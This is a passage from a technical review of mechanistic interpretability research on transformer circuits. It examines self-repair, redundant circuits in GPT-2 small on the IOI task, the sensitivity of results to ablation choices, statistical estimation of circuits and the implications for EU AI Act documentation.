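McGrath and colleagues gave a language model prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when experimenters ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives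 later layers of information. But later layers partly compensated for the loss. When the experimenters ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more than before. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

The reason networks can compensate for the loss of a component is still uncertain. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work without those parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 result that gradient descent, on hierarchically structured data, tends to spread predictive power over several components, so the others can compensate if one is lost.

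A model can compensate for a removed component without using a second mechanism. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the preferred answer, and lower it less once the attention layer that promoted that answer is gone. The IOI heads that lower the right name's score behave similarly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), which lowers a word's score if earlier components predict that word and it already appears in the text. When the experimenters replaced the signal that such heads receive from the Name Mover Heads, the heads stopped singling out "Mary" and attended to both names about equally. Knocking out the Name Mover Heads therefore also removes some of the suppression of "Mary", which reduces the damage even if no other head copies the name.

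Some compensation comes only from the way a transformer rescales its residual stream. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads while several models processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, they call the other 0.3 self-repair. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller number amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes more than making up for the loss.

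None of this shows that an undamaged model uses several mechanisms for one behaviour. A head that starts copying names only after an ablation does not explain how the model normally gets its answer.

### Penalising the edges already used

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that GPT-2 small contains several circuits for the same task, all of them active in normal operation. Their search extends DiscoGP, the program that chooses edges by gradient descent and sets discarded edges to zero. For each edge *e*, DiscoGP learns a number *l*ₑ, which a function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1. This value is roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Once one run has produced a set of edges *R*, Chen and colleagues run the search again with an extra penalty:

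overlap penalty = (1/|*E*|) · Σ σ(*l*ₑ), summed over the edges *e* in *R*

Here |*E*| is the number of edges in the whole model. The search minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and DiscoGP's existing penalties. A new circuit may reuse an old edge, but doing so increases the penalty.

On IOI, Chen and colleagues obtained a circuit A with 1,158 edges and a circuit B with 1,289. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on all the prompts. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, though this is about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On the other tasks, which test grammatical agreement and Python documentation, the penalised searches gave pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11%,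 and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

A and B overlap much more in components than in edges. Of the components that appear in at least one of the two circuits, 64.2% appear in both. But each circuit includes more than two-thirds of the model's components, so two random selections of the same size would overlap by about 54%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also found that circuits made of whole components overlap even when the tasks are unrelated, such as addition and a question-answering benchmark. So the shared components are weak evidence that A and B share a mechanism.

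A bigger problem for the claim that both circuits operate side by side is that the model fails without A's edges. When Chen and colleagues removed all of them, the model still had 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, but it chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the hand-built XOR network, by contrast, removing either pair of units leaves the other pair giving correct answers. Perhaps the 96 edges that A and B share are vital to both circuits, or perhaps B works only when thousands of other edges are removed too. Either way, B is not an independent mechanism that could do the task without A. The search also selected for this result, because DiscoGP penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task.

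Chen and colleagues went on to collect 20 circuits for IOI, and repeated the exercise with other discovery programs.

| Program and setting | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average circuit size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, new random starts only | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the task answer only | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
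| Edge Pruning, matching the full output | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |
| ACDC, discarded edges get corrupted values | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, discarded edges set to zero | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.50% |

The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which the program tested the heads within each layer. This order plays no part in the model's computation, but changing it changed the resulting circuit. With corrupted values, about half of an average circuit still appeared in every run.

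With the overlap penalty, the 20 DiscoGP circuits shared 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that further searches do not converge on a common core. But this ratio can only fall as circuits accumulate, because each new circuit can add edges to the total but can only remove them from the shared set. A better comparison is with 20 random circuits of the same size, which would almost certainly share no edges and would together cover roughly 14,000, nearly twice as many as the DiscoGP circuits did. The shared set also fell to 11 edges with the sixteenth circuit and lost none with the last four, although the penalty discouraged reuse throughout.

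Those 11 edges are also enough to get the right name more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest that such shared edges may be "essentially indispensable", which is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion. The 20 circuits could be one small mechanism with 20 different sets of 900 or so edges added to it.

### A theorem about sums

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that five edges add 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 to the right answer's lead, and that the model answers correctly whenever the total is at least 4. All five edges together add 10, but the edges worth 3 and 1 are enough on their own, and so are any two of the edges worth 2. The first pair has no edge in common with any of the others.

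The proof shows by counting that such sets exist. There are ten ways to choose two of the five edges but only three possible totals (3, 4 and 5), so some pairs must have the same total. A transformer has far more edges. If their effects on the logits roughly add up, and if there are more subsets than distinguishable totals, some subsets must have almost the same effect. A further count shows when two of these subsets will also overlap little. Small differences between their effects do not matter as long as the right answer leads by a large enough margin.

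However, two sets of edges can have the same total and both be wrong. The edge worth 3 has the same total as the edges worth 2 and 1, and neither set reaches 4. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a pruned circuit's logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what they needed to prove. They also assume that the effects are at least approximately additive. That is reasonable for small changes to the full model, but these circuits leave out about 97% of the edges.

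The counting argument also weakens as prompts are added, because the two sets have to match on every prompt. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges, one for each of its 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which gives 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. Each additional prompt at least doubles the number of totals that the proof allows for. By 156 prompts there are at least as many possible totals as subsets, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. The theorem therefore shows how a model could have many sufficient circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 small does have them comes from the experiments.

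Even where the theorem applies, it probably does not describe several mechanisms. The network with five edges performs one computation, adding five numbers and comparing the total with 4. The edges worth 3 and 1 are enough to reach 4, and so are two of the edges worth 2, but each set is part of that computation rather than an alternative to it.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues tested the subsets of the 11 shared edges to find the smallest that could still do the task. They found a circuit with three edges, which form a single path:

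1. from the input to the first MLP
2. from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

The model chooses the right name 86.7% of the time when every edge outside this path is set to zero. Chen and colleagues then removed only this path's edges from the full model.

| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
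| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They take the second row as evidence that no component is indispensable. That is true of each of the three edges alone, but the third row shows that the model needs at least two of them. Redundant parts, like the two inputs of an OR gate, often produce this pattern. If anything, the table shows that three of the 32,491 edges matter a great deal in this model.

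The third row is odd in two other ways. The three edges lie on one path, so removing any one of them blocks it, and removing a second should have no further effect on that path. The extra damage must come through other routes. For example, the first MLP sends its output to every later layer, and head 10.7 also influences the last few components. The score is also surprisingly low. A model that had merely lost track of which name was repeated should score about 50%, but the damaged model scores 31%, so it usually prefers the repeated name. Chen and colleagues do not explain either result.

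They acknowledge that the three edges together look essential. Deleting all three from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy when barred from using them. But they argue that this holds only if we treat IOI as one task. They split the prompts by the order of the names, so that the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other. Within each group, DiscoGP found small and accurate circuits that avoided all three edges.

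But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. If the right answer always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name, without detecting that the other name occurs twice. Detecting the repetition is what makes IOI worth studying. The new circuits may therefore solve a simpler problem. Chen and colleagues do not test whether either circuit works on the other group of prompts.

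### Whether the search finds circuits or builds them

Surprisingly, head 10.7 is the only head that contributes in the three-edge IOI circuit, which usually gets the answer right. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a Negative Name Mover Head because, in the full model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of "Mary". When they patched its direct path to the output, the model's preference for the right name grew.

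This may be because the circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs. Without them, the head has no basis for attending to one word more than another and should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. It would then lower each word's score in proportion to how often the word occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher score. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits what is known about the head. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves IOI in a way that the full model does not, using a head that normally works against the right answer.

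The same could be true of the larger circuits. Choosing which connections to keep can be a kind of training, as *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) demonstrates. The paper's search method leaves a network's random initial weights unchanged and only selects which of them to use. In a large untrained image network, it found a subnetwork that classified photographs as accurately as a smaller network trained normally. The whole untrained network could not classify anything, so the search had created that ability.

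*Break It Down* (2023), which also looks for subnetworks by learning what to keep, runs the same search on a model with random weights as a control. If the search does equally well there, a subnetwork's success is no evidence of what the trained model has learned. Chen and colleagues report no such control. Their search has less freedom than one that selects individual weights, because each edge carries the whole output of a head or MLP. But with more than 32,000 edges to switch on or off, it may still have enough freedom to find a circuit that performs well in a random model.

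Bhaskar and colleagues, who developed Edge Pruning, concede that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent the computations behind them. Experiments with Edge Pruning also provide the best available evidence on how much of a circuit comes from the search rather than the model. The program normally searches for circuits that reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. When Chen and colleagues used this objective, their two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.34. When they changed the objective so that only the answer to the task mattered, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064. On the Python task, it fell from 0.344 to 0.109.

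The task objective, which scores only the answer, lets a circuit differ much more from the full model. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), a version of the DiscoGP paper, defines this objective so that a circuit scores better when it gives more probability to the full model's preferred answer. The accuracy scores are even more lenient, because they record only which of two names gets more probability. The full model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so a circuit that gave it 99% would score very well on the task objective and badly on the stricter one. So would a circuit that succeeded only by suppressing the other name, since it would be unlikely to reproduce the model's probabilities for thousands of unrelated words.

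Chen and colleagues instead argue that the stricter requirement forces the search to keep edges unrelated to IOI, and that these general-purpose edges make the circuits look more stable than they are. They may be partly right, since some of the edges that appear every time probably help the model predict any name, not specifically the correct one. The stricter circuits are also larger, but size alone does not explain the agreement between them, because random circuits of about 500 edges would overlap by less than 1%.

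The drop from 0.34 to 0.064 at least shows that much of the variety among circuits depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. If GPT-2 small contained many complete mechanisms for IOI, it is not clear why requiring circuits to reproduce more of its output would make the searches find more similar ones. Even under the stricter objective, though, the two least similar circuits shared only about a third of their edges. Some of the other edges may do very little, but we cannot tell how many from overlap scores.

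### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz avoided optimised masks by testing all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The choice of those 12 still depended on the intervention method, and the first of two studies shows how misleading that dependence can be.

In that study, the model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options labelled A and B. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. On eight of the ten questions, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 could each produce at least half of the full group's effect. Zeroing the group also reduced the lead on rephrased questions, and on ten new questions it reduced the lead by 24%. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably report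 a mechanism for recalling capitals that has redundant parts.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with the values they take on other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. Later layers evidently rely on this nearly constant signal, so zeroing it does damage, but Yavuz found no sign that it carries information about which city is correct. Zeroing the separate subsets weakens the same signal in different ways, so this is not evidence that the model has different ways of recalling a capital.

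This matters for the DiscoGP circuits because that program also sets everything outside the circuit to zero. A circuit must therefore include edges that supply the constant signals its components need, and two circuits might differ mainly in where they get those signals. Zeroing cannot be the whole explanation, because Edge Pruning replaces discarded edges with corrupted or average values, and its circuits also varied widely when only the task answer counted.

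The second study used the two-step questions, in which patching 12 neurons with their values from the first step can change the answer. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer to the first step is Simba, and the right final answer is Scar. Patching as few as four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B changed the final answer to Simba.

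These neurons were much more specific to their question than those in the first study. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different question, using values from that question's own first step, the right answer lost 9% to 18% of its lead. On the original question, the typical loss was more than 150%, enough to reverse the model's preference. However, patching in values from an unrelated question also removed around 85% to 92% of the lead. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, so subsets that disrupt "Scar" are not necessarily alternative mechanisms for producing "Simba".

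Disjoint subsets of neurons (subsets with no neuron in common) that could each change the answer were much more common when the model was unsure than when it was confident. But Yavuz chose the threshold between "unsure" and "confident" after seeing one model's results, so the exact size of the difference deserves little weight. The three models also answered different sets of questions. Disjoint subsets were least common in Qwen3-1.7B, which was also the most confident on the questions that all three could answer.

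The five-edge sum shows how roughly additive effects could produce this pattern. Its contributions total 10, so two sets that share no edges can each reach a threshold of 4, but they cannot both reach 6, because that would take a total of 12. A confident model's larger lead acts like the higher threshold, so the number of separate subsets can change from one question to another even if the neurons contribute in the same way.

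## Changing the analyst's settings while model and task stay fixed

An experimenter who ablates part of a network has to put some value in its place, and a circuit that passes with one replacement can fail with another. For example, the hand-built XOR network outputs 1 when its four hidden units contribute more than 0.3 in total. If we zero OR and AND, the other two units give the right answer on every input. If we instead replace OR and AND with their averages over the four inputs, 0.75 and 0.25, OR minus AND adds 0.5 to the total on every input. The total on (0, 0) is then 0.5, so the network outputs 1 when it should output 0.

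Both tests use the same network and the same circuit. We test whether two units can compute XOR when we set the other units to zero, and whether they can when we set the others to their averages, which keeps their usual contribution but removes any information about the input.

### Why the ablation is part of the question

We can write a head's output on a prompt *x* as μ + δ(*x*), where μ is its average over a set of prompts and δ(*x*) is its departure from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this sum to explain why zero ablation and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. Zeroing removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(*x*). Yavuz's neurons mattered when zeroed but hardly at all when they took their values from other questions, so nearly all their effect came from μ.

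Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a larger set of the researcher's choices than an earlier comparison by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, and concluded that a faithfulness score reflects those choices as well as the circuit. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports at each position what share of the characters so far are "x". From one edge between the input and an attention head, the head uses only the characters' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling the edge's value from another prompt therefore preserves everything the head uses, so the circuit can omit the edge, whereas setting the value to zero removes the positions, so the circuit must include it.

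Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit but searched for it by resampling, so their programs appeared to miss it. Miller and colleagues instead scored the programs against the edges that matter under resampling, and adapted two of the three programs to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Nobody disputes what this network computes, and the choice between the two "true" circuits depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

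In trained language models, the choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit works at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) presents a way to train a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. Its circuits for completing Python documentation work when discarded edges take their values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B fell to zero, although a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. In models without this training, the circuits that still worked after a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges. Small circuits may be more sensitive because the experimenter replaces more of the network.

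Changing the ablation method can also change a conclusion about what circuits are for. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used resample ablation, edges from circuits for common or rare tokens helped slightly more on prompts with tokens of the same kind. This advantage was not statistically significant under mean ablation and disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that it came from the resampled values, not from specialisation. That may be right, but under zero ablation the larger models' circuits had an accuracy of 2% or less when tested across the different kinds of prompt, so there was almost no room for an advantage to appear.

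### One circuit with many scores

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

- the units into which the researcher divides the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to ablate
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

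They then rescored the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had rated 87% faithful. The original paper described the circuit as edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the score on the median prompt was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did using resampled activations instead of averages. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

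The order of averaging and calculating percentages also had a large effect. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave a much higher figure for the IOI circuit.

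An average can also hide poor performance on individual prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero. Miller and colleagues object that a circuit could look faithful because very high and very low scores cancel out, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

They also suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm, with other settings. The rescoring does not establish this, because it changes only how the same circuit is measured. It does show that "87% faithful" means little without a description of the test.

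### The case for one best ablation

If some replacements are better than others, researchers might be able to agree on the best one. Miller and colleagues found that a replacement can mislead when they tested another published circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, because those activations supplied a wrong answer.

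Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage spoofing. A spoofed model either treats the prompt as though it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that it never met in training. They distinguish spoofing from deletion, which is the loss of whatever information the part supplied, and argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion alone. So they ask how well the model could possibly perform without the part. Their answer, optimal ablation, replaces the part's output with the constant

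*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*)) over the task's prompts

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the part fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the part's average.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement does less damage than the best constant, provided that the replacement carries no information about the prompt. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants. The damage from a random draw is the average of the damage from each possible constant, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The result covers zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation, but not patching from a matched corrupted prompt, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with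 the original and so carries information about it.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that most of what the older methods measure is spoofing. Among circuits of 1,000 edges, the best one under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best one under mean ablation and 88% lower loss than the best one under resampling.

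They also point out that the hand-found IOI circuit compares much better with optimised circuits under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, optimised circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-found one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size was only 29% better. This supports the method if the hand-found circuit is roughly correct, which is part of the dispute. A less strict test could also narrow the gap between good and bad circuits.

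Even if we accept the proof, it shows only that the constant is the best answer to Li and Janson's question. Which parts can do the whole job alone is a different question. The constant cannot vary from prompt to prompt, but it does depend on the set of prompts, so it can supply information they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Li and Janson concede in an appendix to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is the correct one. They also concede that some spoofing can remain, since a part that always sends a strong and exact signal may have no neutral value.

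Their most serious concession is that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But the circuits Chen and colleagues extracted suggest that a search can assemble a working circuit from parts that normally do something else, and adjustable constants give the search more freedom to do so.

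One could avoid a special constant by training the network with dropout, so that it learns to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson object that this would change the network under study and encourage it to spread the same computation over many parts, which would make it harder to interpret.

Researchers can also implement optimal ablation in different ways. Li and Janson adjust the constants and the choice of edges together, and aim to match the full model's predictions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits each part's constant in advance with only that part ablated, and optimises for the correct next word. Constants fitted by ablating one part at a time may not be the best ones for ablating hundreds together. The two targets can also favour different circuits. If part of a model lowers the model's score on IOI because the same behaviour helps with other text,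 a circuit without that part does better at IOI but imitates the full model less closely.

A standard ablation would not make the circuit unique either. In the hand-built XOR network, each pair of units gives the right answers when the other pair is ablated, as long as the ablated pair adds a constant above −0.7 and at most 0.3. Optimal ablation would use such a constant, so both pairs would pass.

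### Circuits as statistical estimates

Even with every setting fixed, the circuit depends on which prompts the researcher happens to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll. For one clean prompt *x* and one corrupted prompt *x*′, the score of an edge *e* is

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) = *Y*(*x*, with *e* taking its value from *x*′) − *Y*(*x*)

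where *Y* is the chosen metric. This score is exact for that pair of prompts. But researchers want a circuit for the whole task, so they need the average score over all the pairs that might occur. They estimate it from a limited dataset, then apply a rule that turns the estimates into a set of edges.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. Scores from EAP, the fast approximation, varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

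The average can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, and with EAP's noisier scores it would be 10% or more. But when the analyst keeps only the edges above a cut-off, an edge whose average is just above it can drop below it in the next sample, and a circuit may contain many such edges. More prompts would reduce this problem but would not correct any consistent error in EAP.

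Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change when the data is resampled. Using the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the whole circuit search on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for new datasets from the same generators and 0.799 for reworded prompts.

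The low average combines two different cases. For IOI, the bootstrap circuits in GPT-2 small had an overlap of 0.67 and disagreed with the full model on 11% of prompts, while those in Llama-3.2-1B had an overlap of 0.39 and disagreed on 66%. With newly generated datasets for Llama, the disagreement fell to 15% and the overlap rose to 0.86. Much of the instability in the larger model therefore seems to come from failed searches, and two circuits that both fail to reproduce a behaviour are not evidence that the model has two mechanisms for it.

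Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed, changed the method, and compared the resulting circuits with the median circuit, the most typical of those found. The results for IOI in GPT-2 small are more informative because the circuits there had similar, fairly low error.

| How the program estimates edge scores | Edges in the circuit | Disagreement with the full model | Overlap with the median circuit |
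|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 12 | 10% | 0.391 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 20 | 11% | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 5 | 10% | 0.042 |
| Gradient at the clean and corrupted ends only | 19 | 11% | 0.696 |

An overlap of 0.042 between circuits of 5 and 20 edges means that they share one edge. The 12-edge circuit shares nine edges with the median circuit, so much of their difference is in size. The measure of disagreement may also be too lenient. On subject-verb agreement in the same model, most settings produced a circuit with a single edge, which matched the model about 94% of the time, but one edge seems unlikely to determine whether a verb should be singular or plural.

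Méloux and colleagues' widest comparison used a task in which GPT-2 small completes a date range such as "from 1812 to 18" with a later year. Varying several settings at once produced 330 circuits, and pairs of them often differed greatly. Yet all the circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The researchers acknowledge that their overlap measure counts every edge equally and could obscure a stable core surrounded by edges that vary between circuits.

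Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit rerun the search on bootstrap samples and report the resulting circuits' average overlap and how much their error varies. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, test the effect of changing them, and try several strengths of intervention. For example, when they corrupted prompts with random noise in GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2.

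These checks would distinguish disagreement due to sampling from disagreement between zeroing and resampling, which look alike in a single result. Collecting more prompts reduces sampling disagreement, but the disagreement between zeroing and resampling would persist even with unlimited data.

### Seven choices varied together

Méloux and colleagues mostly changed one or a few settings at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, Ajay Mahale crossed seven of them for IOI in GPT-2 small: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the rule for setting circuit size, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

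Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. In the others, no circuit met the size rule. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and only 1% of pairs had an overlap above 80%.

Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The main version states whether the behaviour depends mostly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed in size. If *n*ᵢ of the *N* analyses produce statement *i*, the chance that two analyses produce different statements is

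*F* = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *F* was 73.2%. Of the statements, 47.9% attributed the behaviour to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to middle layers.

Circuit size accounts for much of the apparent contradiction between "early" and "late". The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", and the second most common was "late layers, sparse". A small circuit of the strongest edges could sit mainly in late layers, while a larger circuit that contains it could have most of its components in early ones. Both statements would then be true of the same model. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, so the study often compared circuits of very different sizes.

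Mahale's controls show how much of the disagreement remains.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

For random circuits of equal size, the last two figures were 42.3% and 38.2%, so the search does find something about the model. But 27% understates the disagreement among small and medium circuits, because every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed.

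The metric made the biggest difference of the seven choices, although it had almost no effect on circuit size, which depended mainly on the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts. Comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics, measures how much removing the circuit harms the behaviour. It accounts for 52% of the circuits in the study because the size rule rejected most of the candidates under the other three metrics. A circuit can score well on comprehensiveness without being able to perform the task alone. This may help explain why average accuracy on IOI was only 51%, about chance, at the smallest sizes and 95% at the largest.

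Many of the 7,561 circuits are therefore poor candidates for a mechanism, and the differences among them are weak evidence that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms. Mahale replies that circuits of every size succeed on different prompts, so they are not interchangeable. This conflicts with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits with different edges perform the same computation.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared. One of the seven search objectives in the software failed to run, and the software does not include optimal ablation. Adding optimal ablation could lower the measured rate of disagreement, since the extra analyses could agree with the most common statement. Its absence therefore does not make the measured rate a lower bound, as Mahale argues it does.

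### Filing a circuit with a regulator

Mahale chose this form of statement because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 11 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write documentation that lets authorities assess whether a system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

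None of these passages mentions circuits, and a provider could describe a system's general logic from its design. Mahale's result matters to a provider who chooses to offer a circuit as evidence, because two competent auditors could examine the same model with the same software and file statements that name different layers.

Mahale proposes a test for such evidence. The provider lists every defensible combination of settings, with a published source for each option, and runs them all. The statement is acceptable only if its most common version accounts for a large enough share of the results. Mahale considered thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. The most common statement about IOI reached 41.1%, and the simplest statement for an affected person, which had two possible versions, reached 72.9%, so both fell below all three thresholds.

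Requiring analysts to disclose how much their conclusion depends on their settings is sensible, but agreement between settings does not show that a statement is true. In Mahale's control, random circuits with 1,000 or more edges always produced the same statement because they touched every component of the model. They would pass the test at any threshold, even though we can learn nothing from them about how the model does IOI.

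The test also counts all disagreement as a defect in the evidence. If one auditor zeroes the discarded parts and another resamples them, both may be right because they are answering different questions, as with the compiled transformer. A standard could require the provider to specify the behaviour, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the circuit size before anyone tests whether the remaining choices change the statement. Mahale's main controls fix one of these at a time, so they do not show how much disagreement would remain under such a standard.

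Regulators still have some time to decide. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the supporting standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

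## Whether one circuit serves every input of a task

Discovery programs such as EAP rank edges by their average score over a dataset of prompts and keep the highest-ranked ones until the circuit is faithful enough. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that this procedure assumes the same mechanism handles every prompt and cannot return more than one circuit.

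Suppose a model uses edge A on half of the prompts, edge B on the other half and edge C on all of them. A and B each score 4 where the model uses them and 0 elsewhere, while C always scores 2. All three edges average 2, so the program puts them in one circuit, and the averages don't show that the model never uses A and B together. An edge that raises the right answer by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest averages zero, so the program leaves it out even though it affects the answer on every prompt. A pathway that the model needs on only one prompt in fifty will barely affect the averages.

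Méloux and colleagues found that edge scores vary widely between prompts, and they treated this variation as noise around a true average. Some of it could instead arise because the model handles different prompts in different ways.

### One circuit from two tasks

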